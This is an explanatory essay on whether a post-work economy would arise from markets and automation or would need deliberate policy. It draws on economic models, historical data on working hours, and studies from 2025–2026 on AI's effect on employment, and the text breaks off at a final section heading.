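# Whether a Post-Work Economy Comes About by Itself or Has to Be Designed

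## What a post-work economy would be, and the two views of how it comes

In a post-work economy, nobody has to hold a job to live decently, though people may still choose to work. No country has one. The idea is much older than modern AI, but it has moved into ordinary politics in the last few years, partly because AI now does a good deal of office work that used to need a person, and partly because some of the richest people in business have started to predict that jobs will become optional.

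People who expect a post-work economy disagree about how it would arrive. The emergence view is that markets and technological progress will bring it about without a plan. The design view is that technology only makes it possible, and that most people will end up unemployed and poor unless governments create laws and institutions to establish it.

In a post-work economy, people can live without a job, whatever their age or savings. Surgeons and bakers could still work, for the money or because they like it. Mass unemployment doesn't qualify, because people who have lost their jobs to machines and can't pay the rent still need work, even if there is none. Early retirement doesn't qualify either, since it frees only people of a certain age or with certain savings, and usually depends on other people continuing to work. An heir living on dividends doesn't make an economy post-work, because other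 people still need jobs.

For an economy to fit the definition, three conditions have to hold at the same time:

- The labour condition: production takes little human labour. "Little" means no more than people would do willingly if none of them needed the job to live.
- The income condition: people have an income without a job, and it is enough to live on decently.
- The social condition: other people accept a life without a job, and those who lead one find it worth living.

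One of these conditions can easily be met without the others. Mass unemployment caused by machines would meet the labour condition but not the income condition. If a government paid everybody a comfortable income tomorrow, it would meet the income condition, but people would still be needed for work such as driving buses, and too few might turn up. The labour condition depends mostly on technology. Income and acceptance depend much more on ownership, law and custom, and most of the disagreement is about these two conditions.

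### The emergence view

The usual starting point is John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which the British economist wrote during a world depression to argue that the long-run outlook was excellent. His argument rests mostly on compound interest. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year multiplies about seven and a half times in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1 per cent a year. He therefore predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires average growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He also distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them puts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may have no limit, but absolute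 needs do, and Keynes expected people who had satisfied their absolute needs to turn their energies to something other than getting richer.

Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week as a remedy for a social problem in a world where economic need had already gone, and did not calculate it from productivity. He thought people would be unhappy with no work at all, so they would try to share out whatever was left as widely as possible. Three hours a day, he wrote, was "quite enough to satisfy the old Adam in most of us".

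Keynes's prediction assumes no important wars and no important increase in population. He warned of "technological unemployment", meaning that people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, though he called this a temporary phase. He also dreaded the prospect of leisure. He feared a general "nervous breakdown", and judged that most wealthy people without duties had failed disastrously at living well. The only preparations he recommended were "mild" ones, such as experimenting in the arts of life.

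Keynes's essay doesn't cover how the gains would be distributed. He supposes that everyone will be eight times better off "on the average", but that average could be reached even if many people had nothing. He names no law or institution that would pass the gains on to people with neither capital nor a job, and he doesn't explain who would arrange for work to be shared.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, predicted in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. He compared having a job to growing vegetables in the backyard, which some people enjoy even though buying them is easier. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk had earlier suggested a "universal high income" to sustain such a world but had given no details of how it would work. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, explains that a basic income provides a minimum, whereas Musk expects AI and robots to produce so much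 that everybody lives well. Musk was still using the phrase at Tesla's shareholder meeting in December 2026. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), he said there that superintelligence combined with humanoid robots was the only path to a good future he could foresee.

Musk has also said that money itself will eventually stop being relevant. This is probably the emergence view at its purest: if machines make nearly everything for nearly nothing, nobody needs much of an income, and the income condition more or less takes care of itself. But a person with no income can't buy cheap things either. Somebody will own the robots, the land and the power stations, and that somebody needs a reason to hand over what they produce. Musk himself seems to see the gap. In a post of April 2026, which *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026) reproduces,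 he wrote that the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI was a universal high income "via checks issued by the Federal government". That is a design, if a thin one. Congress would have to pass a law, set an amount and find the money. (Musk added that the cheques would cause no inflation, because output would grow much faster than the money supply. The essay's reply is that this is possible but wishful thinking.)

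Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, is often listed with Musk among people who predict the end of the working week, but he fits the list less well. In 2023 he said that a society where people only had to work three days a week was "probably OK", and that freed labour could go into elder care and smaller school classes (Fortune, 2023). He later predicted that humans would not be needed "for most things", but he only posed a question about the week: "Should we just work like 2 or 3 days a week?" The headline *Bill Gates says a 2-day work week is coming* (Fore, 2025) presents that question as a forecast. In a letter of January 2026, he wanted people to spend the year working out which policies would best spread the wealth (Fortune, 2026). By August he was clearly on the side of design. He complained that "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era", and *Bill Gates fears world leaders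 are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) reports his call for governments to build new institutions before unemployment rises sharply.

Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, is more cautious about dates. In Fortune (2025), he guessed that people in the developed world would work three and a half days a week "in 20, 30, 40 years". He expects the transition to need managing. At Davos in early 2026, he said there would be "civil unrest" if AI automated an entire profession at once, and Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted to phase the technology in and to retrain, relocate and "income-assist" the people it displaced. Even if Dimon is right about the shorter week, people would still have jobs, so the result would fall short of a post-work economy.

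### The design view

Musk, Gates and Dimon are all fairly confident about the labour condition, and they turn to governments on the question of what people will live on. Post-work writers on the political left started with that question decades earlier.

André Gorz, a French social philosopher, argued in *Farewell to the Working Class* (1980) and *Paths to Paradise* (1983) that microelectronics was already reducing the labour needed for production, and that the central political question was how to distribute the saving. He thought that without intervention, this change would split society into a minority with secure, well-paid jobs and a mass of people who were unemployed or ran errands for that minority. He proposed cutting everybody's hours in planned steps while protecting their incomes. In one version, each person would owe society 20,000 hours of work over a lifetime, about ten years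 full time, and would receive an income for life in return. Until the 1990s, Gorz rejected an income without a work requirement because he thought it would do nothing to end the exclusion of people without work, but he then changed his mind.

Kathi Weeks, an American political theorist, makes two demands in *The Problem with Work* (2011): a basic income and a thirty-hour week with no cut in pay. Machines matter less to her argument than to Gorz's. She criticizes the belief that a person earns a place in society through a job, which she finds hard to reconcile with the amount of necessary work, such as housework and care, that people do without pay. She makes these demands partly to get people to ask why income should depend on employment. Her argument is therefore mainly about the social condition.

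Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams go furthest. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), they demand full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income, and a weaker work ethic. On the emergence view, automation happens by itself, but Srnicek and Williams argue that it depends on wages. Firms buy machines when machines are cheaper than people, so where wages are low enough, firms will keep hiring people for work that a machine could do. Technical progress therefore doesn't guarantee even the labour condition. Higher wages and a basic income would make labour more expensive and push firms to automate.

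These books are all political theory, and they give reasons to think that a good outcome needs a programme, but much less reason to think that a government could carry one out. People who study offices make a more practical version of the argument. In *AI will not give you Fridays off*, Schawbel (2026) accepts that shorter weeks benefit both workers and firms, but calls the forecasts of Dimon and Gates "almost certainly wrong", because companies tend to turn saved time into more output. On his figures, the American working week has shrunk by only four hours since 1950.

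### When the answer depends on how far automation goes

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, takes a conditional position between the two views. He told Fortune that "if the economic value of labor declines" to the point where labour is not very useful, people will have to rethink how society is structured. If AI takes over many tasks but leaves plenty that people do better, employers will still want workers and most households will still earn wages. Familiar tools (retraining, unemployment insurance, a gradually shorter week) may then be enough, and there would be no post-work economy or urgent need for one. But if AI becomes transformative, meaning it can do every essential task in the economy without human help, Korinek's condition is fully met, and most people can no longer count on a wage because their labour is no longer needed.

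The emergence view is therefore weakest when its technological forecast comes true. The further automation goes, the less work people have to do, and the less they can rely on the labour market for income.

How far and how fast automation will go is a separate dispute. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Musk that labour is heading towards full automation but doubts his dates, because robots remain expensive and specialised and progress in a very old technology tends to get harder. If she is right, the income problem would arrive later but be no smaller.

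### 40% unemployment or a three-day week

In *AI, Unemployment and Work*, an April 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, the George Mason University economist Alex Tabarrok points out that a 40% unemployment rate and a three-day working week are, to a first approximation, the same thing, though the first sounds catastrophic and the second wonderful. They differ in how work is distributed, but 60% of people working full time supply as many hours as everyone working 60% of full-time hours.

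In a hypothetical economy, 100 people each work 40 hours a week at $25 an hour, so together they work 4,000 hours and earn $100,000 a week. Machines then take over 40% of the work. Total output doesn't change and, though this is a big assumption, neither does the hourly wage.

| | 60 people at 40 hours | 100 people at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Total wages per week | $60,000 | $60,000 |
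| Weekly wage of each person with a job | $1,000 | $600 |
| People with no wage | 40 | 0 |

The amount of labour and the wage bill are the same on both sides, but they differ in who has an income. On the left, 40 people have lost all of it and the other 60 have lost none. On the right, everyone has lost 40%.

The three-day week in this example spreads the loss of pay across all 100 people without reducing the total. Output hasn't fallen, so the missing $40,000 a week now goes to whoever owns the machines, less what the machines cost to buy and run. Economists would call this a fall in the labour share, the part of national income paid for work. Bringing everybody back to $1,000 a week costs $40,000 in both columns, either $1,000 each for 40 people or $400 each for 100. The emergence and design views disagree about whether that money will return to the 100 people without anybody arranging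 it.

Tabarrok's own answer draws on both views. He is optimistic about the long run and points out that Americans worked nearly 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and work about 1,800 now, without a matching rise in unemployment. But he also writes that governments have more control over the distribution of work than over what AI does to work, and he suggests a policy: "Declare an AI dividend and create some more holidays".

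The comparison is only a "first approximation" because it treats hours as interchangeable, and a redundant call-centre worker can't take over two days of a surgeon's week. Tabarrok grants that AI might make some people unemployable, though he finds this harder to defend than the claim that it will make many people more productive. Employers also pay some costs per head, such as training and (in the United States) health insurance, so a hundred part-timers usually cost more than sixty full-timers. Work isn't optional in either column, since the people on the right still have to work their 24 hours to get their $600.

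### Three policies and the conditions they address

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test and no duty to work. It addresses the income condition directly if it is large enough. In the example, a payment of $200 a week would help, but people would still need jobs. A UBI may also help with the social condition, since everybody receives it and nobody has to prove that they are looking for work. Politicians have begun to support it as a response to AI. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the British minister Jason Stockwood called for a UBI to cushion job losses.

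An automation dividend also addresses the income condition, but it is defined by where the money comes from. It is a payment to the public out of the profits of automation, through a tax or a publicly owned fund. In the example, the money would be some part of the $40,000. A government could pay a UBI out of ordinary income tax, and it could pay an automation dividend far too small to live on. The dividend is attractive because its source grows as wages shrink. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labour, according to *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (Carter, 2026).

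Working-time reduction is a cut in the normal working week or year, usually with weekly pay unchanged. It moves people from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one. Keeping pay unchanged makes it expensive, because a worker who earns $1,000 in 24 hours instead of 40 needs about $41.67 an hour, two thirds more than before. It doesn't meet the income condition, because the income still comes from a job. It does help with the social condition, by giving people a moderate amount of free time while they keep their work and their colleagues. Keynes wanted the fifteen-hour week for much the same reason, and he claimed only that it might "put off the problem for a great while".

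## Whether rising productivity shortens working hours by itself

When an hour of work produces more than it used to, people can take the gain as goods or as free time. A post-work economy can come about by itself only if they take a large part of the gain as free time without a law or a union to arrange it. Economists usually study this choice by looking at what people do when their pay goes up.

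### The income effect and the substitution effect

Suppose a worker earns $25 an hour for a 40-hour week, and the wage then doubles to $50. The worker could now earn the old weekly pay of $1,000 in 20 hours. As people get richer, they tend to buy more of most things they like, including free time. This income effect shortens hours. But an hour off now costs $50 in lost pay instead of $25, and people tend to buy less of something when its price goes up. This substitution effect lengthens hours.

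Economic theory alone doesn't settle whether the income effect or the substitution effect is larger. Rising productivity shortens hours by itself only if the income effect is larger. If the substitution effect is larger, hours rise. If the two cancel out, the worker stays at 40 hours and takes home $2,000, and productivity can grow forever without shortening the week.

Both effects depend on the wage going up. If output per hour doubles and the whole gain goes to the owners of the machines, a worker who owns none has no reason to work different hours. The owners get an income effect without a substitution effect, since a dividend makes them richer without raising the pay they lose by taking an hour off.

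### Boppart and Krusell's model

Most macroeconomic models assume that the two effects cancel, largely because hours per person in the United States have shown no trend since the Second World War. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that the postwar United States is the exception. They find that yearly hours per head across 25 countries fell by about 0.46% a year between 1870 and 1998. They therefore look for preferences under which people choose steadily shorter hours as productivity steadily rises.

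In Boppart and Krusell's model, ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how far the income effect exceeds the substitution effect. If productivity grows by a factor γ each year, hours change by a factor γ^(−ν) and consumption by γ^(1−ν). At ν = 0 the two effects cancel. Boppart and Krusell take rough averages of 2% annual growth in productivity and a 0.4% annual fall in hours, and solve 0.996 = 1.02^(−ν). This gives a ν of about 0.2, so the income effect is slightly stronger. About a fifth of each year's productivity growth becomes free time and the rest becomes consumption. The worker whose wage doubled would work 34.8 hours a week instead of 40 and earn about $1,740.

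In the model, people's satisfaction depends on c × v(h × c^(ν/(1−ν))), where c is consumption, h is hours worked, and v is a decreasing function. With ν at 0.2, the exponent on c inside the brackets is a quarter, so work weighs more heavily on people the more they consume. When consumption doubles, each hour of work weighs as much as 1.19 hours did before. Boppart and Krusell prove that, for people whose tastes don't change over time, only this family of functions makes steady growth in consumption compatible with a steady change in hours.

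If hours fall by 0.4% a year, a 40-hour week will take about 245 years to reach Keynes's 15 hours (0.996^t = 15/40), and by then productivity would be almost 130 times today's level. If productivity grew by 10% a year and wages kept pace, the 15-hour week would arrive in about 50 years. But hours that fall by a constant percentage never reach zero, so the model leads to a short working week and not to an economy in which jobs are optional.

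*Labor Supply in the Future* (Krusell, Olsson and Boppart, 2017) describes an outcome closer to a post-work economy. It argues that the same preferences imply a shrinking share of the population at work, because jobs are hard to divide into ever smaller pieces. The people who stop working would still need an income.

Boppart and Krusell chose ν to match the historical fall in hours, so the match is not evidence that free choice shortened the week. They cite a more independent check, a 2014 study of American households by Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante, whose estimates imply a ν of 0.184. They also mention a rival theory, in which people work long hours to secure a basic level of consumption and work less once they are well above it. That theory also explains the past fall in hours, but it predicts that hours will stay flat from now on, however productive the economy becomes.

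### The record since 1870

Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, testified to a US Senate committee that annual working hours in nearly all high-income countries fell from about 3,000 in 1870 to about 2,000 in 1970 (*AI's Potential to Support Patients, Workers, Children and Families*, 2025). That is a fall of 0.4% a year, the same rate that Boppart and Krusell use. The early numbers are rough. Gresser (2023), in *Southeast Asians work the longest hours*, gives 2,976 hours for Britain in 1870 and 3,483 for Belgium, and Boppart and Krusell note that the first data points in their long series are extrapolations for every country except Britain.

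*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) goes back further and covers the whole world. It estimates that the average worker's annual hours fell from about 3,200 in 1800 to 2,100 in 2025, mostly between 1860 and 1980. Its elasticity of −0.15 means that hours fall by 0.15% when productivity rises by 1%, a little less than a ν of 0.2 implies.

They also write that people took 35–40% of the rise in productivity as free time. This describes the same fact, though it sounds like a much bigger effect. Output per hour rose about 24-fold, but output per head rose only about 15-fold because people worked less. The 35–40% is the share of output they gave up, compared with what they would have produced at the old hours.

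After 1970, working hours in the rich countries diverged. FRED's *Average Annual Hours Worked by Persons Engaged for United States*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and its German counterpart show average annual hours per person in work.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1,990 | 2,427 |
| 1973 | 1,873 | 1,885 |
| 2019 | 1,765 | 1,372 |
| Change, 1973–2019 | −5.7% | −27% |

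In 1950 Germans worked over 400 more hours a year than Americans, and the French worked about 360 more. By 1973 the German and American figures were almost equal, and by 2019 Germans worked roughly 400 fewer hours than Americans. The trends in these data are more reliable than the levels. A newer release of the FRED series puts the American figure for 2019 at 1,797 hours. Hours did not always fall where incomes grew. The Dutch working year lengthened from 1,972 hours in 1950 to 2,104 in 1960.

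At Boppart and Krusell's average rate of decline, hours would have fallen by 17% between 1973 and 2019. German hours fell much faster and American hours much more slowly, so a preference for free time shared by all rich countries can't explain both.

Schor calculates that the United States has used less than 8% of its productivity growth since 1973 to reduce hours, compared with 13% in Britain and between 25% and 38% in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France. She doesn't give her formula. If she counts output given up, as Andreescu and colleagues do, the share is the percentage fall in hours, and the 5.7% and 27% in the table fit her figures well.

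Two other numbers in the testimony are wrong. Schor says that American annual hours have risen by 366 since 1977, or 23%, but the series she cites rises from 1,611 hours in 1977 to 1,861 in 2023, an increase of 250 hours or 15.5%. The error may have come from subtracting 1,611 from the year 1977, which gives exactly 366. She also says that productivity has risen by 400% since 1950, but the figures in her footnote, $22 an hour rising to $83, are an increase of about 277%. Neither error affects her productivity shares, which come from a different calculation.

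### Why American hours seem to rise and fall at once

Even after that correction, Schor's series rises by 250 hours while the FRED series falls slightly over the same period. Both can be right because they divide by different numbers of people.

Schor's source averages hours over everyone who worked at any time in the year. The usual international measure divides total hours by the average number of people in employment, according to the OECD definition quoted by CEPR, a Washington think tank. Suppose a woman works 40 hours a week for half of one year and all 52 weeks of the next. Her hours double from 1,040 to 2,080 in Schor's source, but the international measure gives 2,080 hours per worker in both years, because it counts her as half a worker in the first year and a whole one in the second.

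Much of the American rise is of this kind. *Trends in work hours and labor market disconnection*, an Economic Policy Institute (EPI) report, uses the same survey to track earners aged 25 to 54. Their annual hours rose from 1,817 in 1979 to 1,977 in 2016, with women's hours up 21% and men's up 0.8%. Weeks worked per year grew by 6.4% and hours per week by only 2.2%, and most of the increase came before 2000. An earlier EPI estimate, quoted in Common Dreams' *Americans working more earning disappointing returns* (2013), was 1,868 hours for all workers in 2007, so there has probably been no further rise since then.

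Hours per job also differ from hours per person, since someone with two 20-hour jobs works 40 hours. The American government runs a household survey that counts people and an employer survey that counts jobs. Between 1964 and 2007, the working week got shorter in the employer survey but hardly changed in the household survey. Frazis and Stewart (2010) tried to reconcile the two surveys in *Why Do BLS Hours Series Tell Different Stories About Trends in Hours*.

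Frazis and Stewart rebuilt the employer figures from the household data. They removed managers and other workers the employer survey leaves out, counted each job separately, and replaced hours worked with the hours people would have been paid for. These adjustments explained most of the difference in level between the two surveys but little of the difference in trend. According to IZA World of Labor's *The importance and challenges of measuring work hours*, the main series have moved similarly since the early 1990s, but economists still can't fully reconcile the data from earlier decades.

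Hours per adult matter more than any of these for a post-work economy, because that average includes people without a job. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) finds that Americans aged 20 to 59 worked an average of about 30 hours a week in 1900 and work about the same now.

| American hours per… | Trend | Source |
|---|---|---|
| job, per week | Down, 1964–2007 | Frazis and Stewart |
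| person at work, per week | Little net change, 1964–2007 | Frazis and Stewart |
| person in employment, per year | Down 5.7%, 1973–2019 | FRED |
| earner aged 25–54, per year | Up 8.8%, 1979–2016 | EPI |
| adult aged 20–59, with or without a job | About the same in 1900 and now | Gethin and Saez |

Average hours per adult stayed flat even as the working week shortened, because women moved into paid jobs. AEI's *America is still working* reports that women's labour supply grew by 36% between 1959 and 1979, mostly because more of them had jobs, while the average week for men and women together shortened by 4%. Gethin and Saez find the same pattern in many regions. As countries develop, men's paid hours fall and women's rise, and the two changes often offset each other exactly.

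These are paid hours, or at least hours that count towards national output. Gethin and Saez leave out cooking, cleaning and looking after children, and Andreescu and colleagues estimate that the world spends about as much time on domestic work as on all other work. Some of the apparent increase in women's work was therefore a move from unpaid to paid work.

### Rising incomes, unions and law

It is hard to tell how much of the long fall in working hours came from people wanting more free time as they got richer and how much came from unions and governments, because the two happened together. Between 1860 and 1980, incomes in the industrial countries grew faster than ever before, and workers built trade unions and parties that fought for a shorter day.

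The American evidence partly supports both sides. In 1926 the Ford Motor Company moved its factories from a six-day week to a five-day week, though no law required it, and Henry Ford argued that workers with more leisure would buy more goods, including cars. Gresser puts annual hours for American workers outside farming at 2,316 in 1929. If they started from about 3,000 in 1870, around two thirds of the fall to 2,000 came before any national limit on hours applied to most private employers. The market alone may not have caused this, since unions had been striking for a ten-hour and then an eight-hour day for most of the nineteenth century.

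The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 then set a national standard. Long weeks remained legal, but employers had to pay covered workers one and a half times their normal wage for each hour over a weekly threshold, which started at 44 hours and fell to 40 in 1940. Meeropol (2026), an economist who reviewed Schor's earlier work, recalls that the leaders of American industry fought the change "tooth and nail".

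The legal threshold in the United States has been 40 hours since 1940, although output per hour nearly quadrupled between 1950 and 2022. The American week probably stopped shortening near 40 hours because the legal standard became the normal full-time job and nothing in the labour market moved it afterwards. Americans may instead have happened to reach the week they wanted in 1940, but it would be odd for that week to be so close to the number in the statute.

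Most research on the gap between American and European working hours concerns taxes and regulation. Edward Prescott argued in *Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?* (2004) that taxes account for most of the gap. A tax on earnings reduces the take-home pay a worker gives up by taking an hour off. If the government returns the money in transfers and services, people are not much poorer, so they have little need to work more to make up for the tax. European tax rates rose after the early 1970s, and hours fell. Prescott's result requires people to respond to after-tax pay much more strongly than most studies of individual workers have found.

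Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote made that objection in *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe* (2005), and attributed most of the gap to unions and labour regulation instead. When European industries declined, unions there demanded shorter hours to share out the remaining jobs. The economists doubt that this saved many jobs but think it changed how whole societies spend their time, because a holiday is worth more when friends and family have one too. They also reject the idea that Europeans have always been fonder of leisure, since Europeans worked more than Americans as late as the 1960s.

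Newer evidence mostly favours regulation as the explanation for shorter hours. Gethin and Saez assembled labour surveys from 160 countries and found that people work less where labour taxes are high, but that the link disappears once they account for regulation and the share of workers in formal jobs. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), a digest of their research, reports that hours are about 20% lower in countries with the strictest rules, such as France, than in countries with none. An increase in social spending of 1% of national income is associated with a 2–3% fall in hours. Hours per adult are only weakly related to national income, at 23 a week in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income ones.

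These are correlations, and voters who want more free time may elect governments that regulate hours. Boppart and Krusell similarly argue that over a long enough period institutions must respond to what people want, and that hours have fallen too steadily across countries for local politics to explain it. Andreescu and colleagues accept that people may have a basic preference for leisure, but say it took major collective campaigns to turn that preference into shorter hours, which is why they call their elasticity "political".

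Even if Boppart and Krusell are right, their result only partly supports the emergence view. Growth would lead to shorter hours, but through laws and collective agreements that people had to campaign for, and the eighty-odd years since 1940 show that a rich democracy can go a very long time without a new one.

### Why the American week stopped shrinking

American employers pay for health insurance per head, so they have a reason to prefer fewer people working longer hours. CEPR and Meeropol both regard this as a cause of long American hours. The overtime premium discourages weeks longer than 40 hours, so the two costs together probably help to keep the week near 40. Insurance can't be the whole explanation, though, because Boppart and Krusell find the same lack of a trend in Canada, where the public system pays for most medical care.

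Stagnant pay is another possible explanation, and it fits the theory. Boppart and Krusell note that median wages in the United States have grown little since the late 1970s, and without a rise in pay there is no income effect. In the EPI figures, the lowest-paid fifth of prime-age earners increased their annual hours by 24% between 1979 and 2016, and the best-paid fifth by under 4%. Most of the growth in the lowest-paid group's annual earnings came from working more, and only a quarter came from higher hourly pay.

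But well-paid workers don't behave as the model predicts. According to figures in Common Dreams, hourly pay in the top tier rose by 30% between 1979 and 2007. With ν at 0.2, that should have cut hours by about 5%, but hours rose by 7.6%. Women moving into full-year work may account for some of the increase.

Status spending might explain why well-paid people keep working long hours. Keynes thought that the desire to outdo one's neighbours could have no limit. If everybody works longer to afford a better house than the people next door, nobody gets ahead or gains free time. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Germans presumably compete for status too, so status spending alone doesn't explain the gap in working hours with Europe, although legal limits on hours would restrain this kind of competition.

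Someone who wants shorter hours may also struggle to get them alone. Employers mostly offer jobs with fixed hours, and a worker who asks for 30 when colleagues work 40 may look uncommitted. Schawbel led a 2018 survey of 3,000 workers in eight countries, in which 34% said they would choose a four-day week if their pay stayed the same, 28% would choose five days, and only 4% wanted no work. Because the question held pay constant, the answers show little about how much pay people would give up for shorter hours, but they suggest that many workers would like a shorter week than the standard one.

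### Free time as schooling and retirement

Defenders of the emergence view can reply that people may have taken their free time at the beginning and end of life, by starting work later and retiring earlier. A flat average for people in their thirties would not show this.

Much of this is true. The American data that Boppart and Krusell use imply that average weekly hours for everyone aged 14 and over fell by about a quarter between 1900 and 2005. If people aged 20 to 59 worked about the same hours at the start and end of the century, as Gethin and Saez find, nearly all of that fall must have come from teenagers and older people. Boppart and Krusell object that time spent on schooling rose by less than two hours a week per person over the period, too little to account for the drop. But a teenager who leaves a full-time job for school may give up more hours of work than school takes, and the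 schooling figure doesn't cover retirement.

The reply is weaker on cause. Gethin and Saez find that the young and the old work less in richer countries because governments there provide more schooling and public pensions. Once they allow for school attendance and pension coverage, national income no longer predicts hours at these ages. Pensions matter particularly here because they provide an income without a job, and older people who can't get a pension often have to keep working. Growth still plays a part, since a poor country would struggle to pay most of its older citizens enough to live on, but a government has to set up the pension.

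## What automation does to the need for labour and to who is paid

Rising productivity can shorten hours by itself only if pay rises too. But automation can raise output without raising pay, because the machine replaces the worker. How workers fare then depends on how much work is left that people do better than machines, and on who owns the machines.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

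*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. New technology changes which tasks each does.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. People do 60 of them and machines do 40, so the labour share is 60%. If output is 100, wages total 60. Displacement happens when machines take over tasks that people did. If they take over ten, people are left with 50 and the labour share falls to 50%.

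Firms usually automate a task because a machine does it more cheaply, so automation also raises output and the demand for the 50 tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. If output rises by 5%, total wages are half of 105, or 52.5, which is less than the original 60, so workers as a group lose. They gain only if output rises by more than 20%, the point at which total wages return to 60.

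A machine that is barely better than the person it replaces is worse for workers than one that is far better. Both displace the same number of people, but only the second makes the rest of the economy much richer. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first kind "so-so" technologies and give automated customer service as an example.

Reinstatement is the appearance of new tasks that people do better than machines. In 1900, for example, nobody worked as an air traffic controller or a database administrator. In the model, new tasks replace old ones, so the number of tasks stays at 100. If ten new tasks for people replace ten old ones that machines did, people do 60 tasks again and the labour share returns to 60%. With output at 105, total wages are 63. Reinstatement always raises the labour share, whereas the productivity effect can raise wages even as the labour share falls.

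Nobody keeps a list of the economy's tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used data on American industries to infer how tasks had changed. When the labour share in an industry fell by more than changes in wages and machine costs could explain, they counted the difference as displacement. When it rose by more, they counted the difference as reinstatement.

| Effect on the demand for labour, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
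|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net | about 0 | −0.35% |

For four decades after 1947, machines took over old tasks about as fast as people found new ones. After 1987, machines took over tasks faster, especially in manufacturing, and people found new ones more slowly. The net loss was about a third of a per cent a year, or roughly 10% over thirty years. Productivity also grew more slowly than before, so it did less to offset the loss.

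These estimates are indirect. When an industry automates some tasks and creates others in the same few years, the estimates capture only the difference, so both effects are probably larger than the table shows. Other changes, such as weaker unions or a few firms coming to dominate a market, can also lower the labour share, and the method may count some of that decline as displacement.

The decades after 1947 still support the emergence view in one respect, because new tasks kept pace with automation without anybody planning them. But those tasks also kept people in jobs. If new tasks always create as much work as automation removes, the economy keeps needing about as much human labour as before and never meets the labour condition for a post-work economy.

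### AI and employment in 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has some of the most detailed data on whether AI has begun to reduce the need for labour. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the group where a model could do the most work rose by about 4%. The paper finds no evidence that AI has displaced workers across the whole economy.

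Young workers have done worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

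Employers have opened this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing them. The Dallas Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, also finds that fewer young people are moving straight into these occupations from outside the workforce, and it thinks the effect on total unemployment has been slight. The losses are in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace tasks. Where they use it mainly to help with their work, employment is flat or rising, as the task model would predict.

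Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the difference in trends began before ChatGPT was released, and the gap is wider in ADP's records than in national surveys.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, also sets out explanations other than AI. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and two studies find that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall between those dates. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, since they learn more slowly away from their colleagues. AI is unlikely to have caused the fall in hiring in 2022, when the models could do very little. But the gap has kept widening long after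 interest rates peaked, so AI probably accounts for some of it by now.

AI's effect on employment is hard to find in the workforce as a whole. According to SIEPR, the unemployment rate since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. In Census Bureau surveys, only 5% of American firms report that AI has affected their employment, and they are split evenly between gains and losses. A large Danish study found that AI changed how workers spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings.

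Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked at the mix of occupations, reasoning that AI would shrink those it could automate. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they reported that the mix was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab repeated the analysis in October 2026 and again found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

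*We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that firms that adopted AI increased their headcount by 10.2% over the next two years, though all of the growth came from the firms that spent most heavily on it. The study covers more than 21,000 American firms and uses spending data from Ramp, the finance company that published it. Its title claims too much, because the adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms. A firm that uses AI well may also take customers from firms that don't, so employment could rise at the adopters and still fall overall.

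### Why jobs can outlast most of their tasks

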